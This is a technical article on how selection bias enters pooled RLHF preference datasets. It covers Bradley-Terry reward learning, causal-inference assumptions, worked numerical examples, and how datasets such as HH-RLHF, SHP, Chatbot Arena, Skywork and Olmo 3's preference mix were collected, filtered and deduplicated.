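# Correcting selection bias in preference datasets pooled from many sources

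## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what a causal question about it is

A preference dataset records which of two responses to the same prompt a person liked better. Developers of language models use such datasets to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response to a prompt, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it was the central step in the standard recipe for training assistants around the time ChatGPT came out. Learning from preferences is now one of several stages in a longer recipe.

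The comparisons often come from several sources, meaning datasets or collection channels that each have their own prompts, response-writing models and raters. A pool is the single training set made by merging them. Selection is any process that makes some comparisons more likely than others to enter the pool. Selection bias is the error that results when the people or texts in the pool differ from those the developer cares about in ways that affect the answer. Epidemiologists and social scientists have long worked with data that wasn't collected at random, and their methods for doing so make up the field of observational causal inference. Applying those methods to preferences requires some adaptation, starting with what a reward model estimates.

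### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The training record contains the prompt, the two answers and one bit for which answer the rater preferred. The bit alone doesn't show whether the rater cared about the name or simply liked the longer answer.

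Getting from bits to scores requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward $r$ gives, for a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$,

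$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the last bracket is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to the first response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The gap equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward of 3.1 is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

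Training is maximum likelihood. If $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the other one, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a small head that produces a single number, and lower the average loss over the dataset by gradient descent, usually in one pass to avoid overfitting. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of text features, this training is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

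Suppose $n$ people compare the same two responses and $k$ of them prefer the first. As a function of the gap $d$, the total loss is $-k\log\sigma(d) - (n-k)\log\sigma(-d)$, and its slope is $n\sigma(d) - k$. The slope is zero where $\sigma(d) = k/n$, so the fitted gap is the log-odds of the observed share. The loss has no term for who the $n$ people were or how their choices reached the dataset, so neither affects this result. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, similarly criticizes the standard pooled likelihood for dropping the rater's identity and fitting an average rater who may not resemble any actual one.

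After learning the reward, the developer trains the language model (the "policy", $\pi$) to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. The exact solution is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards responses with higher reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) solves this formula for the reward and shows that the reward gap between two responses equals $\beta$ times the difference of their log-ratios $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A developer can therefore put the log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement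 learning. DPO is simpler to run, but it offers no protection against selection because it maximises the same likelihood over the same comparisons.

### The labels nobody recorded

A developer wants to know how people would choose between responses they have not yet seen. This is a "what if" question, and statisticians have a standard notation for it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the example of a fourth grader who could spend a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the ordinary one. The child has two potential outcomes, a test score under each programme, but only one can ever be observed, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, describe it as a missing data problem.

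Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the idea to preferences. The treatment is the prompt and two responses shown to the rater, and the outcome is the rater's label. Each person has a potential label $L(x; y, y')$ for every prompt and pair of responses that could have been shown, which is 1 if that person would choose $y$ and 0 if they would choose $y'$. The dataset contains one or a few of these labels per person, and the rest are missing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average potential label is $\sigma$ of the reward gap. The gap a developer wants is therefore the log-odds of an average over mostly missing labels, but training estimates it from the recorded ones. The estimate matches the gap the developer wants only under certain assumptions about how the recorded labels were collected.

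In Holland's framework, a cause, or treatment, must also be something that could have been different for the same unit. He counts schooling as a cause but not a student's race or gender. By that test, the pair shown to a rater is a treatment, while the rater's profession is an attribute, at least for the duration of a rating task.

One fair objection is that people may have no settled preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent raters in two real RLHF datasets. Filtering out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The notation still holds, but a potential label is only what a person would click, given that wording and that moment. Correcting for selection can recover what people who were never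 asked would have clicked, but those clicks may still not reflect considered judgments.

The missing labels matter most when they are missing for a systematic reason. The propensity of a comparison, response or rating is the probability that it was produced or recorded. Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced the term for the probability that a unit receives a treatment, given its recorded characteristics. The designer of a randomised experiment sets this probability and so knows it, but anyone using a pooled dataset usually has to estimate it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat the model that wrote the responses as the counterpart of the propensity, and note that developers do not always know which model that was. The responses sometimes came from a mixture of several models.

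A confounder is a factor that affects both which comparison a person sees and which response that person prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a hypothetical case in which medical experts and untrained users write their own prompts. The experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers. A reward model fitted to these records would learn that jargon itself makes answers more appealing, when the preference actually comes from the experts' taste.

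### Experts, lay people and the wrong sign

A simplified version of that case, with invented numbers, shows how much error the mix of raters alone can cause. People compare a detailed answer with a short one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates a task with no single correct preference using a similar case, in which one user prefers a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. In our example, experts prefer the detailed answer 80% of the time and lay people 40% of the time. The target population is the prompts, responses and people for which the developer wants the learned reward to be right, and 20% of its people are experts. Experts made 600 of the 1,000 comparisons in the pool.

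The detailed answer is preferred in 480 of the 600 expert comparisons and 160 of the 400 lay comparisons. The total is 640 out of 1,000, so the fitted reward gap is $\log(0.64/0.36) = +0.58$. In the target population, the share preferring the detailed answer is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. The correct gap is therefore $\log(0.48/0.52) = -0.08$, and the fitted gap has the wrong sign.

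| Whose choices | Experts among them | Prefer the detailed answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people only | 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| Target population | 20% | 48% | −0.08 |
| Pool | 60% | 64% | +0.58 |
| Experts only | 100% | 80% | +1.39 |

The error comes entirely from the proportions of experts and lay people in the pool, and the sign flips once experts exceed a quarter of the raters. Within each group, raters in the pool choose exactly as those in the target population do. More data of the same kind would not help. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the 64% is already only about 1.5 percentage points, and a hundred times as many comparisons would only narrow the estimate around 64%.

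Getting the reward gap wrong can change how the trained language model behaves, even when the true gap is only −0.08 and the population splits 48 to 52. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that for optimisation a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. By that standard, a gap of +0.3 in place of +0.6 is harmless, but a flipped sign is not. Under the penalised objective, the size of the gap also matters. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the language model starts out equally likely to write either answer, with no third option, the exact solution given earlier has it write the detailed answer 99.7% of the time with the pool's reward and 31% of the time with the target population's reward.

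Expertise here affects who enters the pool and what they prefer, but it is not a confounder, because everyone sees the same two answers. It also becomes a confounder when experts and lay people ask different questions, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's version.

### Unbiased for whom

The 64% figure is correct for the people who made the comparisons. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, distinguish two errors that are often both called "selection bias". An estimate can be wrong about the selected sample itself, or it can be right about the sample but wrong about the general population. The expert and lay example has only the second problem.

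We therefore cannot call a reward biased or unbiased until we have named a target population. The gap of +0.58 is too high for a public that is 20% expert, too low for a hospital product that only clinicians use, and correct for a customer base that is 60% expert. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, makes the same point about medical studies, where both the existence and the size of a bias depend on which population the researcher has in mind. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) states that a study whose target population is unclear cannot estimate a well-defined effect.

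Statistics alone does not determine which population to name. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters, each with a different target. If raters extend the designers' own judgment, the right label is the one the designers would have given, and the mix of experts and lay people matters only because one group may imitate the designers better than the other. If raters provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is medically sound, those with the relevant knowledge should count most, which points towards the 80%. If raters represent the public, they have to resemble it, which points towards the 48%. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. That seems sensible for medical answers, where a single click on "better" combines accuracy, which experts can judge, with length, which is for lay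 readers to judge.

After naming the people, a developer must still decide what to compute about them. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods paper from the social sciences, asks researchers to define the target quantity without reference to any statistical model, and "the reward" does not meet that requirement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when something unrecorded influences the choices, Bradley-Terry training with evenly sampled pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. A developer might have wanted the average of people's individual rewards instead. In the example the two quantities are nearly equal, since averaging the expert gap of +1.39 and the lay gap of −0.41 in the target proportions gives −0.05. With 24% experts they would disagree, because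 the short answer would narrowly win the vote while the detailed one would have the higher average reward. This comparison assumes that log-odds measure how strongly people care, which is doubtful because a group's log-odds may reflect how much its members agree.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another, sharper hypothetical example, in which a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to give less information about it. Reweighting the customers to match all students would correct the makeup of the pool. But if most students have no use for the grant, the reweighted feedback could still favour leaving the information out, and the students who need it would still see too little of it.

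## How comparisons get into a pool

The company in the admissions example at least knew that its raters were its own customers. A developer who downloads a pool usually knows much less. For every comparison in it, someone wrote or picked a prompt, models or people wrote two responses, a person or another model judged them, and a curator decided whether to keep the result. Each of those choices made some comparisons more likely to enter the pool than others. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from descriptions of real datasets and pools by their builders or later auditors.

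### Who chose the prompt

HH-RLHF, a dataset of chats that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, consists of two collections made under different instructions. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that workers in the helpful collection asked for open-ended help, such as a poem about friendship, while workers in the harmless collection tried to draw out unsafe or biased answers, for instance by asking how to hack a phone. The label marks the more helpful response in the helpful collection and the safer one in the harmless collection. The instruction is therefore a confounder, because it affects both the prompts and the labels. A polite refusal can lose under one instruction and win under the other, and a developer who merges the collections without keeping their names trains on both labels as if they reflected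 the same standard.

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities. Reddit users wrote the questions and answers, and the builders inferred the labels from votes. They kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later, because an earlier comment has had more time to collect votes. Questions in AskAcademia tend to be formal requests for advice, while AskAnthropology invites open discussion of culture. Le and colleagues point out that because community members write the responses in SHP, the community shapes those as well as the prompts and votes.

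Raters on public chatbot sites and in PRISM write their own prompts, like the medical experts in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example. Assigning prompts at random would remove the link between a person's background and the texts they see.

Curators choose the prompts in the large training mixtures, often by trying out mixes and measuring the results. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open language models, lists 259,922 prompts in a preference mix called Dolci Instruct DPO. Of these, 30,248 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 6,523 (2.5%) came from the multilingual dataset Aya. The team had decided early on to cap WildChat at 35% of the prompts. They drew up nine candidate mixes by hand and picked the final one by experiment. This is a reasonable way to build a good assistant, but a topic's share of the resulting mix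 doesn't show how often people ask about it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) was less selective, gathering 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Judging by the part labelled for topic, 40% of the prompts are requests for information, 33% concern code and 4% concern creative writing. More than 95% of the pairs are in English and about 2.5% are in Chinese.

### Which models wrote the responses

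UltraFeedback draws four responses to each prompt from a set of 17 models, and GPT-4 rates them. With so many models, no single model's habits correspond closely to the preferred responses. In part of Dolci Instruct DPO, by contrast, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the two texts, and the labels rest on the heuristic that the larger model's response is usually better.

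Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out what a fixed pair of writers does to the data. Suppose the model behind the chosen responses uses bullet points with probability $p_c$ and the model behind the rejected ones with probability $p_r$, independently of each other. Someone who always guesses that the response with bullets won, and tosses a coin when both or neither have them, is right with probability

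$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r).$$

If one model uses bullets in 70% of its responses and the other in 20%, someone who looks only at bullets can guess which model wrote which response in a pair and be right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that figure. The overall rates can also hide the problem. One model may use more bullets than the other on math questions and fewer on coding questions, so the difference cancels on average, but bullets are still a good clue within each subject.

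The habits are easy to detect. Curci and colleagues regenerated the responses in an existing dataset with several fixed pairs of models, including the two Qwen3 models that Olmo 3 used. The chosen response was longer in 81% of the new comparisons, by a median of 524 characters. In the original dataset, which used many response models and an AI judge, it was longer in 55%, by a median of 64. On math problems, a classifier using only formatting, such as bold type and hash signs, also separated chosen from rejected responses, with an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one. Drawing the two response models from a set of nine instead of two, still without a judge, raised the average benchmark score of three of the four language models the researchers trained, but by at most about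 1.2 percentage points over the average fixed pair.

To address the length problem, Olmo 3 removed pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens from the chat and multi-turn parts of the mix. This filter does not correct for differences in formatting.

Even when responses come from many writers, curators can choose which ones are compared. When the Olmo 3 team had GPT-4.1 judge responses from mostly strong models, the resulting data did worse than their older dataset, and they suspected that the responses were too similar. They then always included responses from weaker models and used the worst response as the rejected one. *Olmo 3* calls these changes critical to data quality. The changes also make comparisons between similarly good responses rare, although a deployed reward model will often have to choose between two good answers.

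### Uneven sampling in a public arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators control which models appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited records of about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly released weights shared 29.7%, an average of about 0.36% each.

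The daily figures look even more lopsided. Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in 34% of contests on its busiest day, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. But these peaks are uncertain because they come from a scrape of 5,800 contests between January and March 2025. That is roughly 65 a day if spread evenly, so 3.3% is about two contests. The highest of many noisy days also overstates a typical day, especially for a provider with many models. The estimated shares of all the data are better evidence because they are based on far more contests.

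Removals skew the record further. The operators officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues count 205 that almost stopped appearing without any announcement, and 64% of those were open-weight or fully open-source. Voters never compare a model that disappears in 2024 with one that arrives in 2025. Some providers also entered several unreleased variants at once, including Meta, which had 27 before it released Llama 4. When the auditors tried this, going from one variant to three raised their share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%.

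Several of the auditors work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that its model seemed to appear less often than its rivals. This gave them a motive to look for unfairness, but the contest counts don't depend on that motive.

Access to the data is also uneven. A provider that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt sent to that model. Providers whose models run on someone else's servers often must rely on public releases or request 20% of the data on their own models. Two companies building a pool from the same website would therefore start with different samples of its users.

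### Who did the rating

Paid workers judged the responses in HH-RLHF, Reddit users voted on those in SHP, and self-selected volunteers compared those in Chatbot Arena. These raters are largely anonymous to anyone who uses the data. PRISM, by contrast, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked them about their demographics and stated preferences, and linked the answers to each person's ratings of 21 models.

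In many recent pools, AI models do most of the rating. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) lists an annotator for each of the seven datasets in Skywork's earlier pool of about 82,000 pairs. By its counts, a reward model called ArmoRM labelled 73% of the pairs and GPT-4 another 10%. The remaining 17% have human annotators, but nearly half of these pairs come from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset in which nobody chose between two responses. Its labels record whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses it, and the curators turned them into preferences by rule. A refusal wins if the prompt is harmful, and an answer wins if it is benign. People rated the quality of the responses only in HelpSteer2, which supplies about 9% of the pool.

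ArmoRM's developers trained it on Preference 700K, an older pool with eight sources, including HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback. The preferences of some Reddit communities, recorded in SHP, may therefore still influence data that no Reddit user has seen, and this influence would be hard to trace from the new pool alone.

### What curators filtered out

Merging creates duplicates because pools contain other pools. UltraFeedback supplied 22,303 of the prompts in Dolci Instruct DPO, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) found that UltraFeedback also overlaps substantially with TuluDPO, another popular mixture. Without deduplication, a comparison that appears in three datasets would count three times.

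Deduplication can discard real votes. For a 40-million-pair collection, Liu and colleagues (2025) treated two records as duplicates if they had the same conversation, chosen response and rejected response. If four people compare the same two answers and three prefer the first, the three agreeing records collapse into one, while the dissenting record survives because its chosen and rejected responses are swapped. A 3-to-1 majority, with a reward gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, becomes a tie with a gap of 0. This happens only when several people rated the same pair, and keeping a count of the merged records would prevent it.

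Quality filters also change the mix of topics. Djuhera and colleagues merged five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix. They kept a pair only if a language model rated the prompt good or excellent, a reward model named FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one, and the pair met some further thresholds. Information-seeking prompts, which they associate with instruction following, made up 48.6% of TuluDPO but only 28.5% of the filtered mixture, while math rose from 5.3% to 24.8%. The team had not intended this change and noticed it when instruction-following scores fell short. Of the 20,000 pairs they then added, 17,000 were math and code samples, and only the last 3,000 were information-seeking and reasoning examples meant to restore instruction following.

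Skywork's curators deliberately raised the share of math and code in their 2024 preference dataset. About 93% of their original 378,000 pairs came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. A reward model called ArmoRM had scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The curators ranked the pairs by average score and kept the top 30% of those on math and on code, but only the top 10% of the rest. As a result, half of the remaining Magpie pairs are about math. ArmoRM also tended to score a small Llama model's responses above those of larger models. The curators attributed this to a flaw in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 or 0.05 from the weaker models' scores to restore the order they expected.

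A more serious kind of filter removes pairs based on their labels. FsfairX agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80% of pairs in four of the five UltraMix sources, and the curators dropped the pairs where it disagreed. Like ArmoRM, FsfairX was trained on Preference 700K, which includes UltraFeedback, so UltraFeedback's labels helped train the model used to filter UltraFeedback's own pairs.

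In the previous section's pool of experts and lay people, 640 of 1,000 raters preferred the detailed answer, so a reward model trained on that pool would score that answer higher. A curator who then kept only the labels that agreed with the reward model would discard all 360 dissenting labels. The remaining labels would be unanimous, and the fitted gap would have no finite value, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

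Skywork's 2025 pipeline is more careful than this. When a label conflicts with the current reward model, a panel of language models re-evaluates the pair, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The team also trained a second reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it to test the other pairs. They kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. In an ablation on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising benchmark scores. Many of the discarded labels were probably just wrong.

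That defence is weaker for questions of taste. When people relabelled the human-checked pairs without help from language models, they matched the original human label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The annotators also worked first on pairs that seemed objective and uncontroversial, and threw out those they could not decide. Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences. Better benchmark scores don't settle whether it does, because many of those benchmarks test math, code and facts, where a minority answer is usually a mistake.

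All this filtering can still miss a crude flaw. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before they judge, found a stray formatting marker in Skywork's earlier pool. The marker appeared in every rejected response from one of the Magpie datasets and in none of the chosen ones. That dataset makes up about 30% of the pool, and a reward model could get all of those pairs right just by looking for the marker.

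### What the records keep

A developer can adjust for a rater's background or a response's author only if someone recorded that information and nobody has since deleted it. Such information is routinely deleted. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of training settings, describes preparing Dolci Instruct DPO by removing the metadata attached to each turn and keeping only the speaker's role and the text. This is harmless for that study's purpose, but anyone who inherited the prepared files could not use the removed fields in a correction.

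The table's entries for the pooled mixtures show what a reader can work out about each source from the published documentation. The data files may include less information with each pair.

| Dataset | Generating model | Prompt origin | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Not named for each response | Helpful or harmless collection | Not identified |
| SHP | None; Reddit users wrote the responses | Reddit community | Vote totals only |
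| UltraFeedback | Named in the original release | Source dataset | GPT-4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Both models named in public vote data | Written by the voter; language and topic tags | Volunteer, no demographics |
| PRISM | Named | Written by the rater | Linked to a demographic survey |
| Skywork, 2024 | One model or a list of models per source | Source dataset | Human, GPT-4 or ArmoRM, by source |
| Skywork, 2025 | Varies by source | Source dataset; topic labels for a small part | Varies by source; people checked a small part |
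| UltraMix | Only what its five sources provide | Topic, difficulty and quality, as a language model judged them | Only what its five sources provide, plus a reward model's scores |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Two fixed Qwen3 models for part of the mix, several models for the rest | Source dataset | A GPT judge, or none where model size set the label |

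## When selection distorts the reward, and when it does not

Whether missing comparisons distort the reward depends on whether the text, the rater or the verdict itself influenced a comparison's chance of entering the pool. A pool can yield the right reward even if its topics are badly lopsided. Selection can also produce a wrong reward that more data will not fix, even when the pool looks balanced. Most of the evidence here is mathematical, and the experiments use either simulated raters or HH-RLHF, a single real dataset with two known parts.

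### Three assumptions behind a reward gap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three standard assumptions of causal inference to preferences. Consistency means that the recorded label is the potential label for the texts the person saw, $L = L(X; Y, Y')$. It fails if people favour whichever response stands on the left and nobody recorded the order. Unconfoundedness means that potential labels are statistically independent of the texts people saw, so those who saw one pair have the same tastes as those who saw another. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses had some chance of appearing. Together they give

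$$E[L(x;y,y')] = E[L(x;y,y') \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y'] = E[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y'].$$

Unconfoundedness justifies the first equals sign, consistency justifies the second, and positivity guarantees that the condition in the middle expression can occur. The right-hand side is the share of recorded choices that went to $y$, and under the Bradley-Terry model its log-odds equal the reward gap. The data therefore identify the gap, meaning that enough data would determine it.

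Pairwise comparisons identify only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, since adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. These differences add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 0.5, then A leads C by 1.5 even if nobody compared A with C. The comparisons don't link answers to different prompts, so no correction for selection can establish whether a poem scored 3.1 is better than a piece of code scored 1.2.

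Text data cannot satisfy positivity literally, because almost none of the possible responses have ever appeared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition on features. They assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and correctness, determines the reward, and that every combination of those features could appear. This condition can still fail, for example if professional questions always get formal answers, which makes it impossible to separate a preference for formality from an effect of the topic.

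These assumptions concern who sees what. Pooling also requires the assumption that, for any given text, the people and labels that enter the pool match those in the target population. In the earlier example of experts and lay people, nothing confounded the choices, yet the pool's gap had the wrong sign.

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, makes it easier to see which assumption a given kind of selection breaks. Let $T$ be the text (the prompt and both responses), $C$ the type of rater, $L$ the label and $S$ entry into the pool.

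### Selection on the text, with a correct model

$$S \leftarrow T \rightarrow L$$

Curators who cap a topic's share of the prompts, as the Olmo 3 team did with WildChat, select comparisons based only on their text. Among comparisons with the same text, each label is therefore as likely in those they keep as in those they drop. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, rewrite the training loss in a form that makes its consequences plain. They do so for DPO, but the algebra is the same for a reward model. With unlimited data, and apart from a constant, the Bradley-Terry loss is

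$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $n$ counts how often the pair occurs in the pool and the divergence compares the true preference probability with the predicted one. Each divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If some reward within the model's reach makes every term zero, it minimises the sum whatever the counts are, as long as none of the relevant ones is zero. Selection on text changes only the counts.

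Suppose people prefer the shorter of two summaries 70% of the time but the shorter of two stories only 30% of the time. A pool has 900 summary comparisons and 100 story comparisons, while the target population has the opposite mix. If a reward model can assign brevity a different reward in each task, its estimates of the reward gap between the shorter and longer text will, on average, be close to the correct values of +0.85 for summaries and −0.85 for stories. The shortage of story comparisons makes the story estimate less precise, with a standard error of 0.22 from 100 comparisons, against 0.07 from 900.

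*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) derives the general form of this loss in accuracy. With a correct parametric model and enough data, the extra prediction loss in the target population shrinks in proportion to $\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The matrices $I_T$ and $I_S$ are the Fisher information under the target population and the pool, a measure of how precisely data from each would determine the model's parameters. In the example, the trace is $0.1/0.9 + 0.9/0.1 \approx 9.1$, compared with 2 if the pool had the target's mix, so the lopsided pool needs about 4.6 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. The paper also proves that no other method can improve on plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in this setting. Weighting the comparisons to match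 the target is then unnecessary and tends to waste data.

The result depends on the model being both flexible and correct, and these requirements conflict when a filter removes some texts entirely. In parts of the mix, Olmo 3's length filter removed every pair whose responses differ by more than 100 tokens. A simple formula for the effect of length still gives predictions for such pairs, but they are correct only if the formula holds there. A more flexible model can't learn the effect of length for those pairs because it has no data on them.

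### Selection on the text, with a model that cannot fit

The graph is the same for a misspecified model, one that cannot match the true preferences. But no reward that the model can represent makes every term of the loss zero, so training has to trade off errors between terms, and the counts determine how much weight each term gets.

In the earlier example of summaries and stories, a reward model with only one value for brevity must apply it to both. In the pool, people prefer the shorter text in $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$ of comparisons, so the fitted gap is +0.66. In the target population, they prefer it in 34%, so the gap would be −0.66. Both are maximum likelihood fits to honest labels. Ge and colleagues show that weighting can help in this setting. Here it would move the gap from +0.66 to −0.66, which is the best single value for the target mix but still wrong for every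 summary.

Gopalan and colleagues construct an example in which the mix of comparisons determines which response the trained model ranks highest. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has one adjustable parameter, which raises the first response's implied reward and lowers the second's by the same amount. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, training raises the first because it usually wins, and the second, which is the best, drops to the bottom. If most are between the first and second, training moves the parameter the other way and the second rises. When the other two pairs are equally common, training ranks the first response highest once first-against-third comparisons exceed about 65% of the data. The example assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so neither sampling noise nor a poor training run can explain the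 failure.

Results from such toy models may not apply to real language models, which have billions of parameters. Ge and colleagues themselves argue that large models are close to correctly specified. For reward models, size solves only part of the problem. A large network can represent nearly any function of the text, but it produces one score per response, and when raters disagree there may be no set of scores that reproduces all their choices.

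Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this problem to hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, which instructions they followed and, if it affects their choices, the day of the week. Even if each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly, the average over raters may not follow any such model.

Their theorem describes what training does then, assuming a reward free to take any value for each response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case where both responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same distribution $D$. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each response $y$ gives

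$$E_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = E_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The left side is the Borda count of $y$, its average win rate against responses drawn from $D$. The right side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with it, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Since $D$ is the distribution of responses in the data, changing which responses enter the pool can change the ranking of two responses even if nobody's preferences change.

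This is clearest with near-duplicates. In an invented example, people compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. The last two columns show each description's average win rate before and after a second, almost identical food description is added to the pool, when every pair is compared equally often.

| Focus | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average, one food text | Average, two food texts |
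|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 60% | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Art | 40% | – | 65% | 53% | 57% |
| Food | 50% | 35% | – | 43% | 45% |

Romance beats art 60% of the time, and art beats food 65% of the time. If a single Bradley-Terry model held, romance would beat food 74% of the time, but because raters disagree, the actual figure is 50%. The fitted gap between romance and art is +0.07 with one food text and −0.10 with two, even though 60% of people prefer romance to art in both cases.

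Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard method, with a small penalty on large rewards, can react in this way to arbitrarily close copies. They also produced the effect with text, using a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A neural network trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average reward, but art came first after they added near-copies.

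Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its near-copy then split roughly the weight that one of them had before. With these weights, the average rewards of the three topics barely moved. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee depends on the chosen measure of distance between texts, so someone still has to decide when two answers count as the same. Procaccia and colleagues built their datasets to show the problem and do not claim that it is common. It could certainly occur in pooled datasets, though, because Skywork's deduplication removed only exact copies and a few models often write a large share of the responses.

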